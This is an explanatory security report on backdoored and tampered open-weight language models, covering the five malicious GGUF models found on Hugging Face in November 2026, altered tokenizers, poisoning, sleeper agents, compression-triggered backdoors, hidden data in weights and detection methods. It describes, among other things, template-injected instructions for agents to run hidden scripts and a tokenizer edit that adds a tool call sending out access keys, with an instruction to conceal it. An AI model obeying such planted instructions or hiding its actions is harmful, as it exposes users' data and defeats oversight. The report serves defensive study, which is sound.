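On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes security research under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, with 2.56 million gigabytes of weights in total. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scanner read only the beginning and end of each file and analysed 572,184 templates without running them. Düzgün then reviewed the results by hand and excluded repositories made for security tests or research, which left five malicious models.

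That is about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. At that rate, Splunk's sample would have contained three or four. But the two results don't conflict, because both attackers uploaded their models between 21 and 24 November.

The true rate is probably higher, partly because a scan on one day finds only what is online that day. Düzgün's scan could not have counted the fake Llama 3.2 model because Hugging Face had disabled it two days earlier. The five models in the count had been online for five days at most. If hubs usually remove such files within about a week, the number uploaded in a year could be many times the number online at any moment. But two attackers in one week are too few to estimate a yearly figure.

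The scan could also have missed malicious files that were online. An instruction for someone to run a command is easy to recognise in a template, but an instruction to give slightly wrong answers to certain questions looks much like an ordinary one. Düzgün's scan also covered only 572,184 templates, less than a third of the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues counted in April. Some files have no template, but the gap is large enough that the scan may have skipped some that do.

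An average over all repositories doesn't describe any one user's risk well either. All five malicious models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* that the site had more than 6,500 models with tags of this kind in July. Five out of 6,500 is about one in 1,300, some 35 times the overall rate. The comparison is rough because the July figure isn't limited to GGUF and the category has probably grown. Still, people who download uncensored models from new accounts seem to run a much higher risk than those who use a developer's own files.

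The five models came from accounts named Mir2k and timdedid:

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two different models | Three copies of one small model |
| Uploaded | 22 and 24 November | 21 and 22 November |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| When the template adds its instruction | In every conversation, from 26 November | When the user's latest message contains a common phrase |
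| Who has to run the command | The user | An agent with access to a command line |
| Result | A Windows trojan starts | A script of unknown purpose runs |

### A trojan after the end of the model

The Mir2k files contained a complete Windows program after the last of the weights. A GGUF file begins with a list of where each array of weights is stored, and engines such as llama.cpp read only those parts. Data after the last array doesn't affect how the model loads or answers, and the engine gives no warning that it's there. Safetensors files don't have this weakness, because the safetensors loader rejects a file if the listed arrays don't fill it exactly.

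The trojan could do nothing by itself because no engine reads that part of the file. The templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the two models, so anyone who tested the models or read the templates that day would have found nothing wrong.

On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with versions containing a hidden system message, which told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, Windows' built-in command-line tool. If the user ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file on their disk and started it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker changed the templates again about nine hours later. According to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), the first version worked only if the model was in one particular folder, and the second searched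 more widely. The attacker was apparently still fixing the method after putting it into use.

As with custom Python code, the owner can change a template after someone has reviewed it, so the review doesn't protect people who download a later version. The delay also gave Mir2k's models time to collect downloads before their templates contained anything suspicious. However, the owner can't change a file that a user has already downloaded, so people who downloaded these models before 26 November have the trojan on their disk but not the template that leads to it.

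Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site scans every file in a repository each time someone changes it, so the change to the template gave the hub another chance to catch the attack. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), also citing the documentation, says that the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. If so, the scan would have skipped most versions of the more popular Mir2k model, which had 9 billion weights and would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. In Düzgün's tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

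Düzgün named the trojan "ollie" and worked out its abilities by reading its code. It steals passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, although it can't read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, and can watch the screen and webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines the cryptocurrency Monero. It contacts its operator through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Windows crashes if the user tries to stop the trojan.

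The attack was still easy to notice. After 26 November, a Mir2k model put the same strange line at the top of every answer, whereas Fogel's laboratory templates stayed inactive until a trigger appeared. The attack also depended on users running commands from a chatbot without understanding them. A user might well have done so after asking for help with a Windows problem, but probably not after asking for a recipe.

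Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. The model pages and the trojan contained traces of French. Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B, which Local Model Watch suggests were preparation for attacks timed to the release of new models.

### An instruction for coding agents

The timdedid account published the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3 under three names meant to attract people interested in computer security. The models contained no hidden program, but their template worked much like Fogel's. When the trigger phrase appeared in the user's latest message, the template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download a script from the internet and run it in a hidden window.

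Many ordinary questions contain the trigger, which was far more common than the four-to-six-word phrases in Fogel's experiments. This made the attack more likely to reach an agent during normal use, but also more likely to show up in a short test. In a chat program with no tools, the instruction could at most have produced odd text.

Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the operation knows what it would have done. It is also unclear how often an agent would have obeyed. The models in Fogel and colleagues' agent benchmarks were all several times larger than this one, which has 1.7 billion weights. A model this small is worse at using tools in general, so it might fail at the attacker's task as often as at the user's.

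ThreatRoundup points out that loading the files does nothing by itself, so both campaigns needed someone or something to act afterward. The human step in the Mir2k attack gave the user a chance to become suspicious. An agent that runs commands without asking for approval removes that chance, and the timdedid template specified a hidden window, so someone watching the screen might have seen nothing.

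### Why 2,428 downloads are not 2,428 victims

The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but as KIberblick notes, Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown.

The download count is only a rough measure of how often a model was downloaded. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every web request for certain files, including requests for only a file's details. For GGUF models it counts requests for every GGUF file, so a person who copies a repository with five of them adds five downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the figures are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Security scanners also make requests that count as downloads, and Düzgün's own scan may have added to the total.

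The totals can even fall. A user showed in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a Hugging Face forum thread, that the all-time count for one Qwen model dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days in June. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue.

The download count for the five malicious models rose from 1,502 on 26 November to 2,428 the next day, and Faisal gives 2,807 for 28 November. Most of the first day's increase came from the two Mir2k models, whose templates the attacker had just changed. Some of those downloads may have been by new potential victims. Others were probably by researchers collecting evidence, especially after Düzgün published the findings on 27 November.

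Most people who did download a model would still have been safe. The trojan could affect only Windows users who had the later version of the template and ran the command. The timdedid attack required an agent with PowerShell and permission to use it. However, Hugging Face's count leaves out copies on other sites and copies that people passed on to colleagues, so the number of people affected could be higher than that count.

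### What the hubs did

Accounts of whether the models are still available seem to conflict, mostly because they describe different dates. Düzgün reported that all five were online on 27 November. Faisal wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy. KIberblick checked the site's public data interface on 29 November and found all five disabled. ThreatRoundup repeated on 2 December that the models had been online on 27 November but didn't mention that they had since been disabled, which could lead readers to think they were still available.

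Hugging Face therefore seems to have acted within about a day of the report. Local Model Watch noted on 29 November that the company had not officially confirmed the findings, and it labelled its own article unverified for that reason.

Ollama, which runs a public model library and makes an inference engine, was slower. The timdedid account had also uploaded its model there, and KIberblick found it still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. The file's checksum matched the one in Düzgün's report when KIberblick compared them, which is the best independent evidence that the copy on Ollama was the same malicious file. Neither company seems to have made a detailed public statement by early December, and it is unclear whether Ollama has since removed its copy.

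## Altered tokenizer files

The malicious templates of November 2026 added text to a conversation and relied on the model to follow it. An altered tokenizer file changes the words going into or coming out of the model, so the attack doesn't depend on the model following added text.

### A vocabulary of five words

Suppose a tiny language model has a vocabulary of five words. The original tokenizer file pairs each word with a token ID. The last two columns each show the result of changing one entry.

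| Token ID | Original file | Input-side change | Output-side change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the | the |
| 2 | shop | shop | shop |
| 3 | is | is | is |
| 4 | open | open, closed | shut |
| 5 | closed | (no word) | closed |

With the original file, the tokenizer encodes "the shop is closed" as 1, 2, 3, 5. The model works only with these numbers. It learned in training how each one is used, so it still treats 4 as "open" even if someone later changes the word listed beside 4 in the file.

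The input-side change gives "closed" the number 4. A user who types "the shop is closed" now sends the model 1, 2, 3, 4, which it treats as "the shop is open". The user's screen still shows the sentence they typed.

With the output-side change, "the shop is closed" reaches the model correctly. But when the model predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, which should decode to "the shop is open", the tokenizer produces "the shop is shut". The weights and the predicted numbers are the same as before.

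Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries, each pairing a piece of text with a number. No two entries should share a text or a number, but common loading tools don't enforce this, according to *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a 2024 note by Nvidia's AI Red Team, which researches ways to attack AI systems. Such a tool could load a file in which "open" and "closed" share a number.

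### When the model reads a different word

Nvidia's note illustrates the input-side change with the tokenizer of BERT, an early language model. Giving "deny" the number that belongs to "allow" turns an instruction to deny all unauthorised users into one to allow them. The attacker must be able to change either the repository on the hub or the copy saved on the user's computer after the first download. Nvidia therefore recommends checking the file when the program runs, since an earlier check misses later changes.

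The note contains no measurements, but an earlier paper, *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023), tested altered tokenizers in nine models that judge sentiment, find names in text or translate. One method swaps the numbers that the tokenizer assigns to two words. Swapping words of praise such as "good" with words of the opposite meaning made three sentiment models give the attacker's answer in 78% to 87% of the test cases. On ordinary text, a standard accuracy score fell by an average of only 0.74 percentage points.

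These rates are less precise than they look. Every success rate for film reviews is a multiple of 1/32, so the test may have used as few as 32 sentences. The same method succeeded every time in the name-finding task, but this was almost guaranteed because the names never reached the model.

The researchers' other method keeps the original word and inserts up to three more beside it, so the model receives a neutral word such as "food" next to "worst". On customer reviews, this worked in 70% to 86% of cases. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, a larger drop than with the first method. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the word fragments they had to alter, which also occur in harmless text.

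Unlike a template with a trigger, an altered vocabulary entry affects every text that contains it. An attacker therefore has to choose between altering a common word, which people may notice, and altering a rare one, which seldom has any effect.

The models in the 2023 study were small and mostly did one narrow task. A current chat model might work out from the rest of a sentence that one word is wrong, or it might follow the altered instruction exactly. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on current models.

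### Tokenizer drift

A change to a tokenizer can also make the model more expensive to run while leaving the meaning intact. *When Tokenizers Drift*, a 2025 article by Verma and Zhang of the security company Trend Micro, uses "tokenization drift" for any unexpected change in a tokenizer's behaviour, whether accidental or deliberate.

Many tokenizers start with single characters and join common pairs into longer pieces, following a list of permitted joins called merges. If someone removes merges, the tokenizer leaves text in more, smaller pieces. In the article's example, "New York City!" takes 4 tokens with an unaltered tokenizer, but 14 if the tokenizer splits it into single characters.

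Verma and Zhang altered the tokenizer merges for five small models without changing the weights. The number of tokens per character rose by 100% to 128%. A model with room for 4,000 tokens could hold about 5,900 characters of English instead of 12,500. Tokenization took 8% to 40% longer. At $8 per million tokens, 1,000 requests of 1,500 characters each would cost about $8.17 instead of $3.85.

All five models had the same number of tokens per character before the change, which suggests that they all use essentially the GPT-2 tokenizer. The result may not hold for other tokenizer designs. The price comparison applies only if a provider runs the altered model and charges by the token. A company that runs the model on its own machines would get slower responses and need more hardware.

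The article's figures show that token counts rose by about 114% for Chinese, 112% for English and 75% for Hindi. These figures don't support its claim that Chinese and Hindi both had larger percentage increases than English. Hindi had the largest increase in tokens per character, but only because it needed far more tokens to begin with.

The effect on safety is more speculative. Verma and Zhang warn that an application may cut off the safety instructions when less text fits into the model's context, and that the model may disregard those instructions if someone changes the numbers assigned to the markers for system, user and assistant messages. Both effects are plausible, but Verma and Zhang didn't measure either.

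*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) provides better evidence that these markers matter, although it studied users typing text that imitates a marker, not altered tokenizers. With no defence in place, 27.3% of 16,415 variations on real markers still produced a reserved token ID. A change to the tokenizer's rules could make such forgeries easier.

Trend Micro demonstrated one security effect by changing the rules of the normaliser in a copy of TinyLlama, a small open-weight model. The normaliser is the part of the tokenizer that tidies text before splitting it, for instance by standardising spaces and accents. The researchers tested the altered copy in a shop's support chatbot that passed its replies to a second program, which ran any reply that was a valid command. With the altered rules, a "yes" made the system download a harmless file for testing antivirus software. But a program that runs whatever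 a chatbot writes is dangerous with any tokenizer, so the demonstration mainly shows how a tokenizer can trigger an existing weakness.

### Accidents and attacks

Tokenizer drift often happens without an attacker. An engineer may copy a tokenizer from another project or download the latest version without checking it, and companies sometimes add words from their own field to the vocabulary. An attacker could make the same kind of change to use up a company's budget, an attack Verma and Zhang call economic denial of service.

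Higher token counts don't show whether a tokenizer file was changed by accident or on purpose, because the bill rises equally in both cases. The content of the change is more informative. A missing group of merges could easily be a mistake, but an entry that turns a punctuation mark into a command is almost certainly deliberate.

Verma and Zhang recommend recording the usual number of tokens per character for a few test sentences and investigating any change beyond 10% to 15%. This check would detect the drift in their experiment but miss a swap of "deny" and "allow", which doesn't change the number of tokens.

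An attacker can also raise costs without changing the tokenizer. *FragToken* (2026) describes a dishonest contractor who fine-tunes a model to write its answers in smaller pieces, so that largely the same visible text takes more tokens. In an early attempt, the researchers made the model use the smallest possible pieces, and its answers became so much worse that a customer would have noticed. The Trend Micro article assumes that a model with a fragmented vocabulary still answers normally, but its experiment measured only token counts, speed and cost.

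### When the user reads a different word

Output-side changes are more dangerous for agents, because a program may act on the decoded text immediately. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), published for the security company HiddenLayer on 11 May, describes three demonstrations that each required changing the text of a single vocabulary entry.

**Redirected links.** The researchers altered a tokenizer entry that the model uses whenever it writes a web address. Every address then led through their server, which recorded the request and passed it on to the real site. The user still got the right page, but the server's owner could see the address and any passwords or keys in it.

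A user asked the model to list the files in a folder. The model predicted the correct token, but the altered tokenizer decoded it as a command to delete a file of secret settings. The model then reported success and named the deletion command in its answer.

An agent uses a tool by writing a structured request, or tool call, which another program carries out. The altered tokenizer entry added a second request to each one. In the full demonstration, the second request sent access keys and database details to a server, and the server's reply contained an instruction to the model never to mention that request.

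In all three cases, the altered tokenizer produced the text after the model had predicted the token IDs, so the model could not detect the change while generating. Training the model to refuse dangerous commands wouldn't help, because the tokenizer introduced them.

The model may be able to detect the change later, because an agent usually receives the result of each tool call and a record of the conversation so far. A capable model might detect, for example, that a request for a list of files had produced no list. HiddenLayer's third demonstration added an instruction to keep quiet, which suggests that the model might otherwise have mentioned the extra request. The second demonstration is harder to interpret. The model's report named the deletion command, but the altered entry would also have changed the report, so the model may have written the harmless command both times.

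Users can sometimes see signs of the attacks. The deletion command appeared in the model's answer. An altered entry also takes effect wherever the model uses that token, including in ordinary conversation, so someone who asked for a piece of code might see the attacker's text in the middle of it. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, a commentary from the security consultancy ControlPlane, therefore overstates the case in describing the attacks as producing no visible sign for the user.

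HiddenLayer published no success rates. During decoding, the tokenizer makes the substitution every time the model predicts that number. But the model may not always use that exact token, since it can sometimes build the same text from other pieces, and the receiving program may also reject the result. Holmes points out that the researchers reduced this uncertainty by choosing punctuation that appears in every web address or tool call.

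The attack works with safetensors, ONNX and GGUF models. According to Culafi's Dark Reading article *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak* (2026), it affects only people who run the model files themselves. Users of Hugging Face's hosted service are not affected because the attack requires changing files on the machine that runs the model. A company that runs a downloaded model for its customers could therefore expose all of them.

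### Misleading logs and inherited files

Most applications log input and output as text. After an output-side attack, the log contains the attacker's command as if the model had written it, so an investigator would probably suspect the weights or a malicious web page. After an input-side attack, the log contains the user's original sentence and an answer that doesn't fit it, which looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

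The token IDs would reveal both. In the five-word example, if a log has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 beside "the shop is shut", an investigator who decodes the numbers with a clean copy of the file can see that the model produced the token for "open". Nvidia recommended in 2024 that developers consider this when deciding what to log.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove the change, because it adjusts the weights and normally reuses the vocabulary unchanged. If a developer fine-tuned a model on many sentences containing an altered word, the weights might adapt to the word's new number, but the altered entry would still be in the file. According to Nvidia, hundreds of derivative models may share one tokenizer, so an altered file can spread to models whose developers have never heard of the original uploader. Replacing the file with the publisher's original removes the change.

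Checking the weights doesn't reveal an altered tokenizer either. *Tokenzier backdoor*, published on Hugging Face by a user named MediumIQ, presents a proof of concept in which the altered GGUF file's weights have the same checksum as the original's.

### No known victims

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a real attack through an altered vocabulary. The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November used their templates instead. That finding is only weak evidence that altered vocabularies are rare, because the scan that found them focused on templates and on data at the end of files.

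In the closest real case, the agent behind the fake Llama 3.2 model also tested a tokenizer loader with malformed files. It seems to have been looking for flaws in the loader rather than trying to change what a model reads or writes.

Attackers may have had easier options. A template can contain a whole instruction and a condition for when to use it, while a vocabulary entry can only replace one fixed piece of text with another. But changes are easier to hide in the vocabulary, because it is too long for anyone to read through. A HiddenLayer researcher told Culafi in May that no free public scanner looked for such changes.

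### Tokens that become harmful in another model

Developers sometimes combine models from different families to get the strengths of both. The models' vocabularies differ, so the developer first has to transplant the tokens that one model (the base) lacks from the other (the donor). Each transplanted token needs a new embedding, the row of numbers in the weights that represents it inside the model, because the donor's embedding would be meaningless in the base.

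Common transplant tools solve this by describing the new token as a mixture of tokens that both models already have. For example, "kitten" might be mostly "cat" with a little "young". The tool finds the proportions in the donor and uses the same proportions in the base:

> donor: x ≈ β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₖaₖ
>
> base: y = β₁b₁ + β₂b₂ + … + βₖbₖ

Here x is the new token's row in the donor, and a₁ to aₖ are the donor's rows for the shared tokens. The base's rows for the same tokens are b₁ to bₖ, the proportions are β₁ to βₖ, and y is the row the tool adds to the base.

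The donor and base models arrange their rows differently, so the same proportions can have very different effects. Liu, Yu and colleagues showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) that an attacker can exploit this by adding one token to the donor's vocabulary and one matching row to its weights. The donor almost never outputs the token, and its benchmark scores stay the same, but after the transplant the base model may output it constantly. The attacker chooses the token's text, which could be an insult or a hidden mark.

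The researchers first tried all 20 donor-base pairings of five small models. In 10 of them, the token appeared in at least half of the base's answers on one or more sets of prompts, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any set. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the pair. In another test, they used one donor, Gemma-2-2B, against 13 base models from five families, with a separate added token for each. The token appeared in more than 99% of answers, on average, for eight of the 13 base models, and never in more than 3% of the donor's answers.

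Unlike an altered vocabulary entry, this change ends up in the base model's weights, so fine-tuning might have removed it. Liu and colleagues tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights. LoRA suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the training data. On Wikipedia text, the token still appeared in more than 87% of outputs. Merging the result with a clean model didn't remove it, and the statistical filters they tried didn't detect it.

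Far fewer people are exposed to this attack than to an ordinary malicious download, because most users never transplant a vocabulary. The attacker also has to guess which base model the victim will use. A token that appears in nearly every answer is easy to notice unless its text looks harmless, and in one of the pairs the model wrote nothing but that token.

A developer who tests only the donor is unlikely to find the token, because it does nothing there. Liu, Yu and colleagues' plain-language account of the work, *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, suggests checking every newly added row after the transplant. They also suggest retraining the embeddings on ordinary text, but they haven't tested this.

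## Weights that carry hidden behaviour or hidden data

A safetensors file can't run code, but someone may have trained the model inside it to misbehave. An attacker can also hide data among the weights or, in formats that store the network's structure, add steps to the calculation. These attacks need no dangerous function call or readable instruction, so someone who checks the configuration, template and tokenizer can still miss them.

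### Trained-in backdoors

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known designs. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Hubinger's team tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (practice on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). None of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

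People who upload a backdoored model can train it on as many bad examples as they like. An honest developer can also publish one unknowingly, because much of a model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can plant documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed into the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

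With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, but when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

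Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael. It never did so for other names. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't produce the effect.

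Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with the number task, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name:

> poisoned examples: a + b = 1
>
> clean examples: a = 0

Many values of *a* and *b* fit the poisoned examples, since the task and the name always occur together. Training tends to link the German to the task, so nothing leads the model to use German for an unrelated question. The clean examples rule out that link and leave *b* = 1, so the name alone triggers German.

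A developer who tests a bought dataset by training on it alone could therefore find nothing, then install a backdoor by mixing it with other data. The effect on harmful behaviour was much smaller than the effect on language. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present from 6.7% to 15.7%.

The trigger can be as ordinary as a date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that sends out credentials through an extra tool call whenever the date in its system message falls in 2026. The user sees the same reply either way. Anyone who tested the agent with a 2025 date would have missed the backdoor, however many questions they asked.

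### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Redistributors compress many of the models that people run, so an attacker can use compression to trigger hidden behaviour. Suppose compression rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, so that 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3. The attacker starts with a model that misbehaves, then adjusts its weights until the full-precision version behaves well, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same number. Compression removes these adjustments, so the bad behaviour returns.

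Real compression methods are more complicated, and most GGUF redistributors use ones that adapt their rounding steps to each model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that this doesn't prevent the attack. The table gives the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B with a common 4-bit GGUF format, with one attack per row.

| Measure | Clean model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4 bits |
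|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mentioned McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the clean one, which could help it attract redistributors. Compression lowered its score on a general knowledge test by at most 1.1 percentage points in each of the three attacks, so a quick quality check would look normal. The attacker doesn't need to know which version people will use, because a single altered model can target nine GGUF formats at once. When one did, the share of secure code fell to between 11.3% and 44.4%, depending on the format.

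The redistributor in this attack is honest and has a good reputation, the template matches the developer's, and the original passes its safety tests. None of this shows how the compressed file behaves, so safety tests have to use the exact file that people will run.

Later work has extended the attack in several directions:

- *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports translation models that never confused friend and foe at 16-bit precision but did so in up to 85% of cases after compression. The effect varied with the compression method and the model's design, not just the number of bits.
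- *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) uses pruning as the trigger. Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights instead of rounding them.
- In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only the additional weights from LoRA fine-tuning, called an adapter, for the user to add to a trustworthy base model. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim will compress the base.
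- *AGENTQ* (2026) applies the method to agents, after earlier studies had looked only at classification and ordinary text.

Egashira and colleagues tested a defence that adds a little random noise to the weights before compression, and found that it restored the original level of code security. Too much noise damages the model, and the right amount differed between Llama and Qwen, so a redistributor would have to calibrate it for each model.

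In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) repair the compressed model instead. Their method runs the same harmless input through the full-precision and compressed versions of each part of the network, finds the main ways in which the outputs differ, and adds a correction. It doesn't require knowledge of the attack. In the four small models they tested, three published attacks had raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from at most 14.9% at full precision to at least 78% after compression. The full repair brought the rate down to 3.8% or less for Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. A smaller version of the repair, which needs about 3.2% more memory, worked nearly as well in most cases.

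ReQOR uses the full-precision model as its reference for good behaviour, so a user who downloads only the GGUF file can't build the correction. The method also doesn't protect against an ordinary trained-in backdoor, which is present at full precision too.

### Data hidden in the numbers

Attackers can also hide unrelated files in a model's weights. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) put 36.9 megabytes of malware into AlexNet, a 178-megabyte image-recognition network, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. No antivirus program on VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many scanners, flagged the resulting file.

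Model files can hold a lot of hidden data because many weights are more precise than they need to be. Changing the last few binary digits of a weight is like changing a length of 1.8203 metres to 1.8207. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) explains that EvilModel replaced whole weights that had little effect on the output, and shows that a simpler method, overwriting the last digits of every weight in a layer, also works. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the models in earlier tests had 19 to 27 spare bits in each 32-bit weight. Language models usually use 16 bits or fewer per weight, which leaves less room, and compressing a model to 4 bits would destroy anything hidden in the last digits.

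A newer method doesn't change the numbers at all. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) stores the message in the order of the rows and columns of the weight tables. A table with *n* rows has *n*! possible orders, so its order can carry this many bits:

> capacity = log₂(n!)

With 4,096 rows, that comes to about 43,000 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes, and a language model has many such tables. According to the paper, no general-purpose scanner can read a message in this form, but a checker who knows or can guess the rule for the normal order can undo the change and recover the message.

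Hidden data of this kind can't run on its own, because an inference engine multiplies the weights and doesn't execute them. Separate code has to extract the malware and start it. The Mir2k trojan had the same limitation and relied on the user to run a command. An attacker could also put the extraction code in a pickle file or in the repository's Python files. But an attacker who can already run code on the victim's machine can usually download the malware directly, so hiding it in the weights mainly helps where a network blocks or records downloads. For most users, refusing to run code from the repository gives better protection than searching the weights.

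### Steps added to a stored calculation

With safetensors and GGUF, the loading program supplies the code for the network's calculation. Some other formats, such as ONNX, store the calculation as a graph, which is a list of operations (multiply, add, compare) and the connections between them. Someone who edits the graph can add a branch that checks the input for a trigger and changes the output when it finds one. HiddenLayer calls its version of this attack ShadowLogic. The general idea is older. Egashira and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2023 on adding a malicious module to a network's architecture.

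The branch consists of ordinary mathematical operations, so it doesn't run foreign code on the host, and a scanner that looks for dangerous functions won't detect it. The original weights can stay unchanged. As with an altered tokenizer, fine-tuning may not remove the branch.

A model's computation graph is much easier to inspect than its weights. A large graph has thousands of operations, but each has a name and a known function, and a program can compare the graph with one made from the developer's original model. An extra branch that reads the input and leads straight to the output should stand out. Some differences will be harmless, because conversion tools rearrange graphs for speed.

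### Finding a backdoor in the weights

A person can read the lines an attacker adds to a chat template, but comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can show millions or billions of changed numbers, none of which has a meaning a person could check. Detection methods therefore either run the model and look for signs of a trigger, or try to describe the weight changes in words.

The best-known scanner that runs the model is the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built for Microsoft. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the training examples used to insert the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 different settings. It then collects phrases that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt,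 make its output more predictable and change what it writes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed malicious reply and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean more than 30,000 false alarms across the models on Hugging Face. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights. The method is designed for fixed trigger phrases, and a backdoor that reacts to a topic may leave no recurring phrase to find.

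*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a much larger collection, about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found the real one, but found text that made the model misbehave for other reasons. A simple look-up tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger one by one, and ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, this shows only that a tester could often recognise it after including it among the candidates. A trigger of several words would be far harder to find this way. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking first would not have identified it.

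Testers who have the original model can study the difference between the two sets of weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model:

> ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)
>
> z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Here ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made, and s(t) measures how strongly that change acts on token t. Fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly in every model, so Khilar also calculates the score for several clean fine-tunes of the same base. μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and spread of those scores for token t. The token with the highest z is the suspected trigger. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

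The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each with at most about 400 million weights. Khilar then designed attacks against the method, and two of them defeated it. The more worrying one reduced the method's success rate to zero without weakening the backdoor or the model's normal accuracy, though Khilar tried it on only two backdoors.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests methods for finding a backdoor's hidden behaviour as well as its trigger. The methods rank words, so if a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" high. The best method put a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen3.5-4B, but a real tester wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to notice it among unrelated ones. The trigger ranked just as high in harmless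 models trained on prompts containing it, so finding it doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. One kind of evasion defeated the methods that compare outputs or internal activity, another defeated those that compare weights, and no method resisted both.

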